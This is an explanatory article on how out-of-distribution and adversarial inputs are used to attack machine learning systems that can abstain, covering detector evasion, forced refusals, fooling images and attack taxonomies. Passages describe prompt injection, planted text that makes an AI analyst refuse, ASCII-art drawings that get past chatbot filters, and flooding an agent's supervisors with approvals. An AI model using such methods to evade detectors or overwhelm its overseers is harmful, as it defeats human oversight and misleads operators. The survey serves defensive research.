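# Outliers as a tool for adversaries: how out-of-distribution inputs are used in attacks on machine learning systems

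## Unusual inputs and systems that can decline to answer

Developers train a machine learning model on a set of examples and then use it on new inputs, such as frames from a car's camera, a bank's payments, or questions typed into a chatbot. Most of these inputs resemble the training data, and a good model handles them well. When an input doesn't resemble the training data, the output can be wrong in ways that are hard to predict, so developers often add a check for unusual inputs and let the system decline to answer when the check flags one.

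An attacker may send a strange input that the system accepts as ordinary, or push the system into declining when it should answer. Attackers may also target whatever happens after the system declines, or hide tampered examples among the rare ones in the training data. All of these attacks build on errors that such systems make even when nobody is attacking them.

### What counts as unusual

The standard mathematical model treats training examples as random draws from a probability distribution $P$, the training distribution, over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label. Nobody can write down $P$ for photographs or emails, so developers have only the sample. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that developers usually assume later inputs will come from the same distribution. This closed-world assumption fails easily.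 Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model trained only on cats and dogs. If the input is a teapot, the model will still return "cat" or "dog", because it has no third output.

An in-distribution input, or ordinary input, is the kind the system learned from. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source. "Outlier" is a broader term for any input or training example that is rare in the reference data or far from it, including rare cases that belong in that data.

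Road traffic provides an example of each. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, consider a traffic-sign detector in a self-driving car for the European market. A Chinese sign is a new kind of object for the detector, which may have no correct label for it. A European sign that appeared in only a few training images is a rare but legitimate case, which the car should handle but may not have learned to. For known objects in strange conditions, Hodge and colleagues use a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The objects are the same, but contrast and brightness have changed. The Chinese sign and the night image are OOD inputs. The rare sign is an outlier but not strictly OOD, since it comes from the same roads as everything else.

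Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, make a similar cut with cats. If cats are the normal data, a dog comes from another distribution altogether, while a LaPerm, a rare breed, is a cat that seldom turns up. They then drop the distinction, for a practical reason. Both animals lie where normal data are thin, in the set

$$\{x : p(x) \le c\},$$

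where $p$ is the density of normal data and $c$ a small cutoff, and the methods that find one are essentially the methods that find the other. So a component that measures rarity will tend to flag the LaPerms along with the dogs. A good part of the trouble with such components starts here.

Researchers also disagree about which inputs a system should flag. Valdenegro-Toro contrasts interpolation, where an input resembles the training data, with extrapolation, where it doesn't and failure is "almost guaranteed". That is too strong for many changes that affect an input's appearance but not its class, such as when a stop sign is seen at night. Yang and colleagues note that developers generally expect models to handle these changes (covariate shift), so most work on OOD detection looks for new classes instead (semantic shift). They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging,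 where a designer may want predictions only for inputs that closely match the training data.

The large general-purpose models behind chatbots have no single training distribution to compare an input with. They learn in several stages from different data, and outsiders often cannot inspect the largest dataset. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) therefore defines "out of distribution" separately for each stage. A request in a little-used language, for example, might resemble data from the first stage of training but not the last.

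### Detector, model and fallback

A system that can decline to answer has three working parts. An OOD detector gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)$ for how unusual it is. The model $f$ does the actual task, such as naming the sign. The fallback is whatever happens when no answer comes out. A threshold $\tau$ connects them:

$$
m(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } s(x) < \tau, \\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau. \end{cases}
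$$

Abstention here means declining to decide in any form. It includes two examples from Yang and colleagues, a food classifier that rejects a user's selfie and a driving system that warns the driver and hands over control. It also includes a chatbot's refusal, a vehicle's safe stop and the escalation of a case to a person. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies abstention to cervical screening, with referral as the fallback. Hodge and colleagues stress that the fallback is part of the architecture, because a detector is of little use unless the system can route decisions in real time and raise an alert that reaches somebody.

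*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between a separate filter that sees the input before the model does, a component that works from the model's output, and a single model that can abstain as one of its possible answers. The choice limits which inputs the system can catch. A filter in front of the model can usually judge only novelty, meaning whether an input is unlike the training data. A component that reads the model's output can also catch ambiguous inputs, such as a scrawled digit that resembles the training data but might be a 1 or a 7. However, the score used to decide whether to abstain then comes from the same network as the answer, so one change to the input can alter both.

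The simplest score of this dependent kind uses the network's last layer. A typical classifier ends in a softmax, which outputs one positive number per class, and these numbers add up to 1. The largest is the confidence, and the score is one minus the confidence. If the largest output is 0.99, for "stop sign", the score is 0.01. If the output spreads evenly over ten classes, the score is 0.9. Research on OOD detection started from this baseline, according to Yang and colleagues, and many later methods refine it.

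No threshold on an uncertainty score cleanly separates unusual inputs from those that resemble the training data. Valdenegro-Toro took a model trained on handwritten digits, ran it on digits and pictures of clothing, and measured how widely its output spread over the classes. The output was highly uncertain for some digits and hardly uncertain for some of the clothing.

### Coverage and selective risk

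Two numbers describe a system that abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Selective risk is its error rate on the inputs it answers. Write $g(x) = 1$ if the system accepts $x$ and $g(x) = 0$ if it abstains, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then, in the form that El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave these definitions,

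$$
\phi = \mathbb{E}_P[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi},
$$

where $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over the distribution $P$. The idea that a classifier may abstain is much older; El-Yaniv and Wiener trace it to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970.

Selective risk and coverage need to be considered together, because a system that rejects everything makes no errors but has zero coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies the framework to scientific reasoning and sets a sensible goal, which is to keep selective risk as low as possible while holding coverage at an acceptable level. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it summarizes how well a score ranks likely errors below likely successes.

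On ordinary inputs, a classifier can avoid most of its mistakes by declining to answer about a fifth of the time. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used a network that was right on 93.5% of its validation images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their procedure takes a target error rate, searches about 5,000 labelled images for a suitable confidence threshold, and returns a bound on the error that holds with 99.9% probability. They then tested the network on about 5,000 further images. With a target of 5% error, it answered 96% of them. With a target of 1%, it answered 78.6% and was wrong on 0.92% of those. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, report a similar result for another network on the same data, which was about 95% accurate when it answered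 everything and 99.5% accurate when it answered only the 80% of images it was most confident about.

These figures are averages over $P$, though, and the bound assumes that later inputs are fresh draws from $P$, which is not the case when an attacker picks them.

### Adversarial examples and what attackers know

An attacker can also alter an input. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model go wrong. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, define it as

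$$
x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne f(x).
$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input, or perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change. With $p = \infty$, the budget limits the change to each pixel, so on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets each pixel change by at most 8. Researchers choose budgets small enough that a person would hardly notice the change. In a targeted attack, the model must output a specific class the attacker chose, which is harder to achieve than just any error.

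How well an attacker can search for $\delta$ depends on their access to the system. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attacker as one with access to the whole classifier, the training and test data, and any defences. Such an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the output and adjust the pixels accordingly. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers test defences under these conditions so that they don't count secrecy as protection.

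A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Sehwag and colleagues assume the attacker sees the probability of every class, while Galil and El-Yaniv assume the attacker sees only the predicted label. The attacker must then either use many queries to estimate how changes to an input affect the output, or prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

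An adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. An attacker who has full white-box access but targets only the classifier, ignoring the detector, is not adaptive, so stopping such an attacker is an easy test of the detector. Against a system that can abstain, an adaptive attacker tries to manipulate both the score $s(x)$ and the answer $f(x)$.

### One day, 10,000 inputs

Suppose a system receives 9,900 ordinary inputs and 100 OOD inputs a day. Its detector flags 5% of the ordinary inputs, which is its false alarm rate, and 80% of the OOD ones. The other 20% of OOD inputs get through, and that share is its miss rate.

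Over the day, the detector correctly flags 80 OOD inputs, misses 20 and raises 495 false alarms. Only about one in seven of its 575 flags is correct, even though it catches four out of five OOD inputs, because ordinary inputs are so much more common that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces most of the flags. A person who reviews every flag would spend most of their time on inputs the model could have answered without review.

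The system answers 9,425 of the 10,000 inputs, so its coverage is 94.25%. Suppose the model errs on 2% of the ordinary inputs it answers, about 188, and on all 20 unusual inputs the detector missed, since none of its labels is correct for them. Selective risk is then 208 out of 9,425, or 2.2%. Without the detector, and with the same 2% error rate on all ordinary inputs, the system would have made 298 errors in 10,000 answers, close to 3%.

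Researchers often test detectors at a false alarm rate of 5%. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass, then report the miss rate, which is the share of OOD inputs that also pass. Many papers call this the "false positive rate" because they count ordinary inputs as the positives.

The operator can move the threshold. With made-up but plausible rates for a stricter and a looser setting, the day looks like this:

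| Threshold | Ordinary inputs flagged | OOD inputs flagged | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (strict) | 20% | 95% | 1,980 | 5 |
| Middle | 5% | 80% | 495 | 20 |
| High (loose) | 1% | 50% | 99 | 50 |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one prevents 15 misses but adds 1,485 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss can do and how burdensome the fallback is. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a score that separates the two populations better.

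An attacker can try to cause either kind of error. Karunanayake and colleagues describe perturbations that make an OOD input look ordinary and others that make an ordinary input look OOD. To get a strange input accepted, an attacker has to bring its score below the threshold, adding to the 20 misses. An attacker who wants to stop the system from working has to raise the scores of ordinary inputs above the threshold, adding to the 495 false alarms. If the operator lowers the threshold to keep strange inputs out, the scores of ordinary inputs are closer to it, and a smaller perturbation is enough to get them flagged.

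## How attacks with unusual inputs are classified

Attacks with unusual inputs differ first in whether they push a detector's score down or up. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, build a classification on these two directions. They consider systems that attach an uncertainty $U(x)$ to each prediction. An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty and an underconfidence attack raises it, and one formula covers both:

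$$
\underset{\delta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \gamma \cdot U(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p < \epsilon .
$$

As before, $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The attacker searches for the change that minimizes the uncertainty $U$ when $\gamma = 1$ and maximizes it when $\gamma = -1$. If the system abstains when it is too uncertain, $U$ serves as the score $s$, and the attacker only has to move it across the threshold $\tau$.

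An uncertainty estimate has no correct value to check it against. Ledda and colleagues reason that uncertainty should rise with the chance of error, so an attack succeeds if it breaks this correlation. Lowering the uncertainty does the most harm when the prediction is wrong, because it removes a warning, while raising it does the most harm when the prediction is right, because people then ignore or recheck a good answer.

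Ledda and colleagues give examples of tools that a person supervises. One counts the people in a crowd and shows police officers the uncertainty of each count, which should be high in bad light. An attacker who lowers the uncertainty leads the officers to trust a count that is too low. Another tool outlines tumours in medical scans, and doctors look harder at the cases with high uncertainty, so an attacker who raises it gives them needless work. Ledda and colleagues class the overconfidence attack as a violation of integrity, meaning that the system gives or accepts something wrong, and the underconfidence attack as a violation of availability, meaning that the system stops doing legitimate work. Their experiments cover only the overconfidence attack.

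The direction in which an attack pushes a model's confidence and the security property it violates have to be separate axes, because the effect of low confidence depends on what the system does in response. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, describe an intrusion detector, a program that watches a network for break-ins, which raises an alarm only when its confidence is above a threshold. Lowering its confidence silences the alarm and lets the intruder in, so an underconfidence attack can violate integrity. *SoK* lists reduced confidence under both integrity and availability. It also remarks that availability is ill defined for a model in isolation. Low confidence denies service only when the surrounding system acts on it, for example when a car brakes or a bank freezes a payment.

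### Integrity, availability and privacy

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first is influence. Causative attacks alter the training data, while exploratory attacks act on the trained system without changing its training. The second is the security violation, which is either integrity or availability. Computer security had long sorted attacks by the property they violate. The third is specificity, which ranges from attacks on one particular input to attacks where any error will do. The paper calls attacks on a particular input "targeted", in a different sense from the targeted adversarial examples above.

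*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives a fuller version of this classification and illustrates its eight classes with a spam filter. A spammer who replaces telltale words with less common synonyms makes an exploratory attack on integrity. An attacker who sends messages mixing spam with the vocabulary of normal mail, so that the filter trains on them and starts blocking real messages, makes a causative attack on availability. This attack is targeted if the attacker wants one specific message blocked.

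The definition of an availability attack has changed. In 2006 it meant causing so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system became effectively unusable. The 2010 version ties integrity to false negatives (harmful inputs that pass) and availability to denial of service, usually through false positives (harmless inputs that the filter blocks). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) went back to errors of both kinds. The 2010 wording is more useful for forced abstention, since wrongly declining to handle a single ambulance call or loan application can be serious even if the system remains usable.

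Huang and colleagues also added a privacy category for attacks that use a filter's responses to infer confidential information about its training. Unusual inputs play a small part in these attacks. A detector's score often reflects how close an input is to the training data, so an attacker who can see exact scores may be able to guess whether that data included a given record or one much like it.

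The Berkeley scheme doesn't cover abstention, because it assumes only two outputs, harmful and harmless. Barreno and colleagues knew this was a simplification, since SpamBayes, the filter they attacked, has a third label, "unsure". They left the extension to future work, arguing that most systems make one basic distinction in practice, in this case between spam, which the user never sees, and normal and unsure messages, which the user does see. This is reasonable for a mailbox, but it means that a spammer succeeds by moving a message from "spam" to "unsure", because abstaining in this filter amounts to accepting.

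Their own mathematics offers a way to add the missing label. They model an attack as a game in which each outcome has a cost to the defender, $C(x, f(x), y)$, that depends on the input, the output and the true label. If $f(x)$ may also be "abstain", two new costs appear:

$$
C(x, \text{abstain}, \text{harmless}) \quad \text{and} \quad C(x, \text{abstain}, \text{harmful}).
$$

If a mailbox shows messages that its filter is unsure about, marking a legitimate message as unsure does almost no harm, while marking spam as unsure does nearly as much harm as accepting it. If a self-driving car stops whenever it is unsure, stopping for an ordinary input blocks the road, while stopping for an input it would otherwise misread may do very little harm. An attacker with full knowledge of the system would push the score in whichever direction does more harm, given how the system handles unsure cases.

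Forced abstention is an attack on availability at the time of use, a category that the scheme's early papers gave little weight. The 2006 table of attacks has no entry for the indiscriminate version. The 2010 paper described such attacks on the learning component as "not common" and suggested that an attacker without control over training would probably find easier ways to deny service, such as flooding a server. That was a fair judgement about spam filters, but it applies poorly to a system with a cautious fallback, where a single input can stop the service.

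### Access to the system

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) intends as common terminology. For predictive systems, such as classifiers, it keeps the categories of availability, integrity and privacy. For generative systems, such as chatbots, it adds misuse, which covers attacks that bypass developers' restrictions on harmful uses. It describes the attacker's means in more detail than the Berkeley scheme does. An attacker may control training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, or may only be able to send queries. The taxonomy also covers whether the attacker can choose the labels of training examples.

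Forced abstention fits the NIST definition of an availability attack, which is interference that disrupts other users' "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. But the attacks NIST lists for predictive systems are only three forms of poisoning and the energy-latency attack, in which inputs make the model use too much energy or time. A security team could therefore cover every item on the list without checking whether an attacker can make the system decline to answer. The list for generative systems is broader because it includes prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under all four properties.

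Unusual inputs that a model accepts are also hard to classify. In the NIST taxonomy, the integrity attack at the time of use is evasion, which requires the attacker to modify a sample so that it stays similar to the original but gets a different prediction. An OOD input sent unmodified doesn't meet this definition. Vassilev and colleagues apply the definition loosely, though. Their real-world cases of evasion include more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks of the company ID.me in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. None of these is a small perturbation of an ordinary input. Dropping the similarity requirement would be better than leaving such cases unclassified.

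Papernot and colleagues give a reason for leaving OOD inputs out altogether. They note that a classifier may confidently label noise, but argue that this matters little for security because a person would not put the noise in any class. This argument works if the harm lies in a disagreement between the model and a human observer. But when a system opens a gate or releases a payment based on the label, with nobody watching, the attacker benefits whether or not a person would have put the input in a class.

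### Who attacks

None of these schemes classifies attacks by the attacker's relation to the system, a distinction that abstention makes necessary. The familiar attacker, such as a spammer, supplies the input, but a third party can interfere with other people's inputs. Barreno and colleagues give two examples. A dishonest merchant might want a network filter to block customers on their way to a competitor's web store. And if a filter blocks every computer that sends an attack, someone can get an innocent computer blocked by forging attacks that seem to come from it. A third party may not need an account. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, has an entry for attackers who alter the physical surroundings from which a system collects its data.

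The operator can also be the attacker. A lender could train a model to give low confidence scores to applicants the lender wants to reject, then present the refusals as caution. Huang and colleagues mention insiders only as a subject for later research. The NIST definitions fit this case poorly because they describe interference with a system, and an operator who builds in the behaviour is not interfering with it. The people who lose access to the service are outside the system and cannot see the scores.

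Attacks can also use an AI system to target the people who oversee it. In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, the entry on chaff data describes attackers who send an AI system large amounts of junk to increase the number of detections, so that analysts waste time reviewing and correcting them. The entry now also covers AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An attacker can swamp an agent's supervisors with minor events to audit or actions to approve. MITRE rates the technique "feasible", whereas it rates many others "demonstrated" or "realized".

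This is the only entry in the three schemes whose target is the reviewers' time, and it is the most relevant one for systems that escalate to a person. It covers only attacks that depend on volume, so it leaves out a single well-placed input that stops a vehicle. MITRE's *Denial of AI Service* leaves it out too, because that entry describes a flood of requests or inputs that consume a lot of computing power. Neither ATLAS nor the NIST list has an entry for a single input that makes a system abstain.

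### The uses side by side

The table classifies the main uses of unusual inputs along all five axes. "Stage" is the point at which the attacker interferes, and the last column shows whether the input is OOD, perturbed or merely rare.

| Use | Push on the score | Property violated | Stage | Likely attacker | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a strange input accepted | Down, or none if the score is already low | Integrity | Use | Person supplying the input | OOD, sometimes also perturbed |
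| Forcing a classifier or vehicle to abstain | Up | Availability | Use | Third party | Perturbed, or an OOD object in the scene |
| Provoking a refusal from a language model | Often none; a content rule reacts instead | Availability | Use | Third party who plants text, or the supplier | Often ordinary |
| Flooding the fallback | Up, on many inputs | Availability, sometimes integrity later | Use | Anyone who can send inputs | Any of the three |
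| Changing the confidence but not the prediction | Either | Integrity if down; usually availability if up | Use, or training by the operator | Supplier, third party or operator | Perturbed, or ordinary if the operator changed the model |
| Hiding an attack among rare training data | None needed | Mostly integrity | Training, with effects in use | Contributor of data | Rare, or made to look rare |

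Several boxes hold a qualification such as "usually" or "often", and these mark the places where the axes give way.

### Availability attacks that let something in

Huang and colleagues describe an attack on SpamBayes with messages that contain a very large vocabulary, up to a whole dictionary. Training on these messages as spam raises the spam score of every word in them, so the filter starts to block legitimate mail. This starts as an attack on availability, but a user who keeps losing real mail is likely to switch the filter off and then see the spammer's advertisements. Barreno and colleagues had already noted in 2006 that an attacker may cause errors in an intrusion detector to force the administrator to disable it.

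The spammer's attack violates availability by its first effect and integrity by its purpose, which is to deliver spam. The Berkeley group classifies it by its first effect. NIST defines an attack partly by what the attacker is trying to do, so its wording suggests classifying this one as an integrity violation. In MITRE's ATLAS, the entry *Erode AI Model Integrity* lists harms that come from lost availability, despite its title. It covers attackers who degrade a model until its owners lose confidence in it, and the harms are lost money and time, including the time people spend doing the model's job by hand.

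The order can also be reversed. Huang and colleagues use "chaff" for extra traffic that an attacker sends through a network while a detector is learning what normal traffic looks like. The chaff makes traffic along one route more variable, so the detector later tolerates a surge there. An attacker who could see only the traffic at the point of entry raised the share of surges the detector missed from 3.67% to 28% by increasing the average load on the links by 10%. This violates the detector's integrity. The surge that then gets past the detector is a denial-of-service attack, which violates the network's availability. ATLAS uses "chaff" differently, for junk that raises the number of alarms instead of lowering it.

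Barreno and colleagues avoided some of this confusion in 2006 by using "attack" only for what happens to the learning system and "intrusion" for what happens to the computers it protects. A similar distinction helps when a system can abstain. An incident report can record the first effect on the system (it accepted the input or abstained) separately from the eventual harm. A single label hides the step in which a person or a fallback rule turned that effect into harm, and that step is often the easiest to change.

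### Triggers that are not rare

When a language model refuses a request, it is abstaining, but usually not because the request is statistically unusual. Developers train these models to refuse by using many examples of forbidden subjects, so a sentence about one of those subjects can trigger a refusal without being an outlier. An attacker can plant such a sentence where the model will read it, as in malware that carries text meant to make an AI analyst refuse to examine it.

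An unusual input can get past a safeguard that blocks its ordinary form. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on chatbots that correctly block a forbidden term in plain English but give the harmful information when an attacker draws the term as a picture in keyboard characters.

Schemes that sort attacks by effect classify a provoked refusal as an availability attack, however common its words are. A scheme that sorts by the input would leave it out. The same is true of the chaff entry, where each minor event that an agent's supervisor must approve may be perfectly normal and only the number of events is unusual. "Attacks with OOD inputs" and "attacks on abstention" therefore overlap, but neither category contains the other. Installing a better OOD detector does not prevent refusals that a content rule produces.

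### The same input by accident and by design

Protesters have immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The camera input would be the same if a child had put the cone there as a joke or the wind had blown it there, so an outlier score computed from that input would also be the same. NIST, however, defines both integrity and availability attacks as "deliberate interference", and its taxonomy excludes failures outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy. Under this definition, a stop caused by a cone is an attack if someone placed the cone to immobilise the car, but not if the wind blew it there.

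In practice, an operator often can't tell whether an unusual input is an attack or an accident. Vassilev and colleagues summarise a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. The detector sends pages it is uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, about 2%. A manual analysis showed that the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. A careless web designer can also produce a cropped or blurred logo, and an operator can't use the uncertainty score to distinguish the two.

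There is still a good reason to keep intent in the definition of an attack, and it is statistical. Suppose a model is wrong on every input in some small set $A$, and ordinary use produces an input from $A$ once in 100,000 times. The set then adds

$$
P(A) = 0.00001
$$

to the average error rate, or a thousandth of a percentage point, and no developer would notice it in testing. An attacker who finds $A$ can send inputs from it every time, and for those inputs the error rate is 100%. Papernot and colleagues make the general point that guarantees in learning theory concern the average loss, so a model can be accurate overall and badly wrong wherever training data were improbable. The Berkeley game expresses the same thing through the order of moves: the defender picks a learning method, and the attacker then picks the distribution of inputs on which the result will be judged.

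In this argument, an input counts as an attack if someone chose it for its effect on the system, whether or not they meant harm. A protester, a fraudster and a bored teenager can all meet this definition, but an error caused by fog does not. A user who gets through a face check by accident in odd lighting has not attacked it, but returning the next day to stand in the same spot is an attack, even though the input is the same. Intent in this thin sense should therefore be part of the definition of an attack, but not of an error. Testers can count a detector's false alarms without knowing who caused them or why. Estimating how often such errors will happen does require considering intent, because a log of past accidents doesn't show how often people will repeat them on purpose.

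## Unusual inputs that a system accepts as ordinary

Attackers who want a model to be reliably wrong have the most room to search outside its training data. Some unusual inputs already score as ordinary, so the attacker only has to find them, while others need a small alteration first.

### Confidence only compares the known classes

A classifier first computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax then turns the logits into confidences. With $K$ classes and logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, the confidence in class $k$ is

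$$
\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}} .
$$

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the model for cats and dogs computes logits of 9 for "cat" and 2 for "dog" on a photograph of a cat, and −41 and −48 on one of a teapot, its confidence in "cat" is 99.9% both times. The very low logits might have indicated that the teapot resembles neither animal, but the softmax discards that information. Training doesn't correct this, because every training image shows a cat or a dog and the model only has to tell them apart.

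Detectors that use other outputs of the network can have a related weakness. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) considers Dietterich and Guyer's hypothesis that many detectors recognise a new kind of object only by the absence of familiar features. If so, an attacker can make the detector accept such an object as familiar by adding a few features that the network responds to, without removing anything strange from the image. The paper calls this error "false familiarity".

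### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave an early demonstration with deep networks in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They evolved images using a program that kept the image with the highest confidence so far for each class, mutated one of these at random, and replaced the stored image for any class in which the mutant got a higher confidence. The procedure did not require the images to be recognisable. Against a network for handwritten digits, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable patterns that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

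AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. When the program mutated pixels independently, the network's median confidence was only about 22% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. A second version of the program built images from regular patterns with symmetry and repetition, and its median reached 88% after 5,000 generations. These images often contained some features of the class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white.

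Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this happens because such networks learn only what separates the classes. A network may then assign "starfish" a region of the input space far larger than the one photographs of starfish occupy. It gives high confidence to an image in that region that is far from any boundary with another class, even if the image is also far from any photograph of a starfish.

Adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class did not protect the digit classifier. After 15 rounds of retraining, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the evolutionary algorithm still found new ones that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. Retraining worked better for ImageNet, where a single round cut the median confidence for fooling images from 88% to 12%. The retrained network had apparently learned to detect the style of the image generator,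 since it also classified 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from a similar generator as fooling images. Retraining therefore helps against this generator, but an attacker can use a different one.

Fooling images also carry over between networks to some extent, so an attacker may not need access to the target. AlexNet gave the intended label to about 21% of the images evolved to fool GoogLeNet, a network with a different design. Averaging the confidence of three networks didn't prevent the attack, since evolution still reached 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Nguyen and colleagues imagined an attacker presenting white noise instead of a face or fingerprint at a security check, where bystanders might not notice the attack.

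### Why confidence can grow with distance

For a large family of networks, confidence rises as inputs get further from the training data in almost every direction. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

A ReLU outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many such patterns, so the network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and computes one such function in each.

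Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't come back to it. With only finitely many regions to pass through, the line must at some point enter one that it never leaves. From there on, every logit has the form

$$
f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k ,
$$

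where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed and $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ is the rate at which the logit of class $k$ changes. Let $k^*$ be the class with the highest rate. Its confidence is

$$
\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*} e^{\,\alpha\langle v_l - v_{k^*},\,x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}} .
$$

Every $\langle v_l - v_{k^*}, x\rangle$ is negative, so the exponentials shrink to zero as $\alpha$ grows and the confidence approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes share the same linear part in a region, and it excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest $\langle v_l, x\rangle$.

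Even a small lead can produce high confidence. In an invented example, one class gains 0.5 per step, its only rival gains 0.4, and the constants are equal. Confidence rises from 73% after 10 steps to 99.3% after 50 and 99.995% after 100, even though the additional steps provide no more evidence.

Rejecting low-confidence answers therefore can't catch these inputs, and neither can rescaling the softmax. The problem also depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose units respond to the distance from stored training examples, assign nearly equal confidence to every class when an input is far enough from those examples.

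The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel brightness has a fixed range and an attacker can't scale it forever. Hein and colleagues therefore tested whether networks are still overconfident within that range. They scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a network trained on digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the four normally trained networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

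Without any scaling, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on noise. A detector based on confidence relies on these gaps, and an attacker can close them. Searching near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence raised the average on noise to 100%. Training the network to give low confidence on noise reduced its average on plain noise to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes, but the average on noise altered by the search was still 98.5%. As with the fooling images, the network had learned to handle the examples it was trained on but not many of the inputs close to them.

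*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) removes the theorem's guarantee of false confidence far from the data by adding an extra class designed to dominate the original ones there. This probably does little against an attacker who stays within the range of valid images, as the attackers in the following experiments do.

### Altering an unusual image

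Sehwag and colleagues combined research on OOD inputs with research on small perturbations to produce what they call OOD adversarial examples. An attacker starts with an OOD image and perturbs it until the classifier assigns it the class the attacker wants.

An attacker has two good reasons to alter an out-of-distribution (OOD) image. In one experiment, a CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.53 on unmodified OOD images, against 0.99 on ordinary ones, so a detector could tell many of them apart. The attacker also cannot choose which class the network assigns to an unmodified image. Perturbing the image raises the network's confidence and steers the image toward a class the attacker chooses.

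Sehwag and colleagues mainly attacked ODIN, a detector that flags images with low confidence after making two adjustments that usually widen the confidence gap between ordinary and OOD images. ODIN caught at least 78% of the unmodified images in every OOD set, and Sehwag and colleagues report that their detectors generally caught close to 85%. With a perturbation budget of 8, ODIN missed between 69% and 82% of altered digits and photographs. With a budget of 16, it missed 97.4% to 99.8%. The highest miss rate was for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles the network was trained on.

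The attack on ODIN only pushed the classifier towards the target class and was not designed to evade the detector, so it was an easier test than an adaptive attack. It still evaded ODIN, because the detector's score was a version of the confidence that the attack was raising.

The second detector did better, missing at most 47.5% of altered images at either budget. It came from a method that trains the network to spread its confidence evenly across the classes on artificial images near the edge of the training data. Even an attack with no limit on the change didn't get close to 100%. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that this was because the network gave the attack poor gradients, meaning poor information on which way to change each pixel, rather than because it was robust. If so, a better search would find more altered images that the detector misses.

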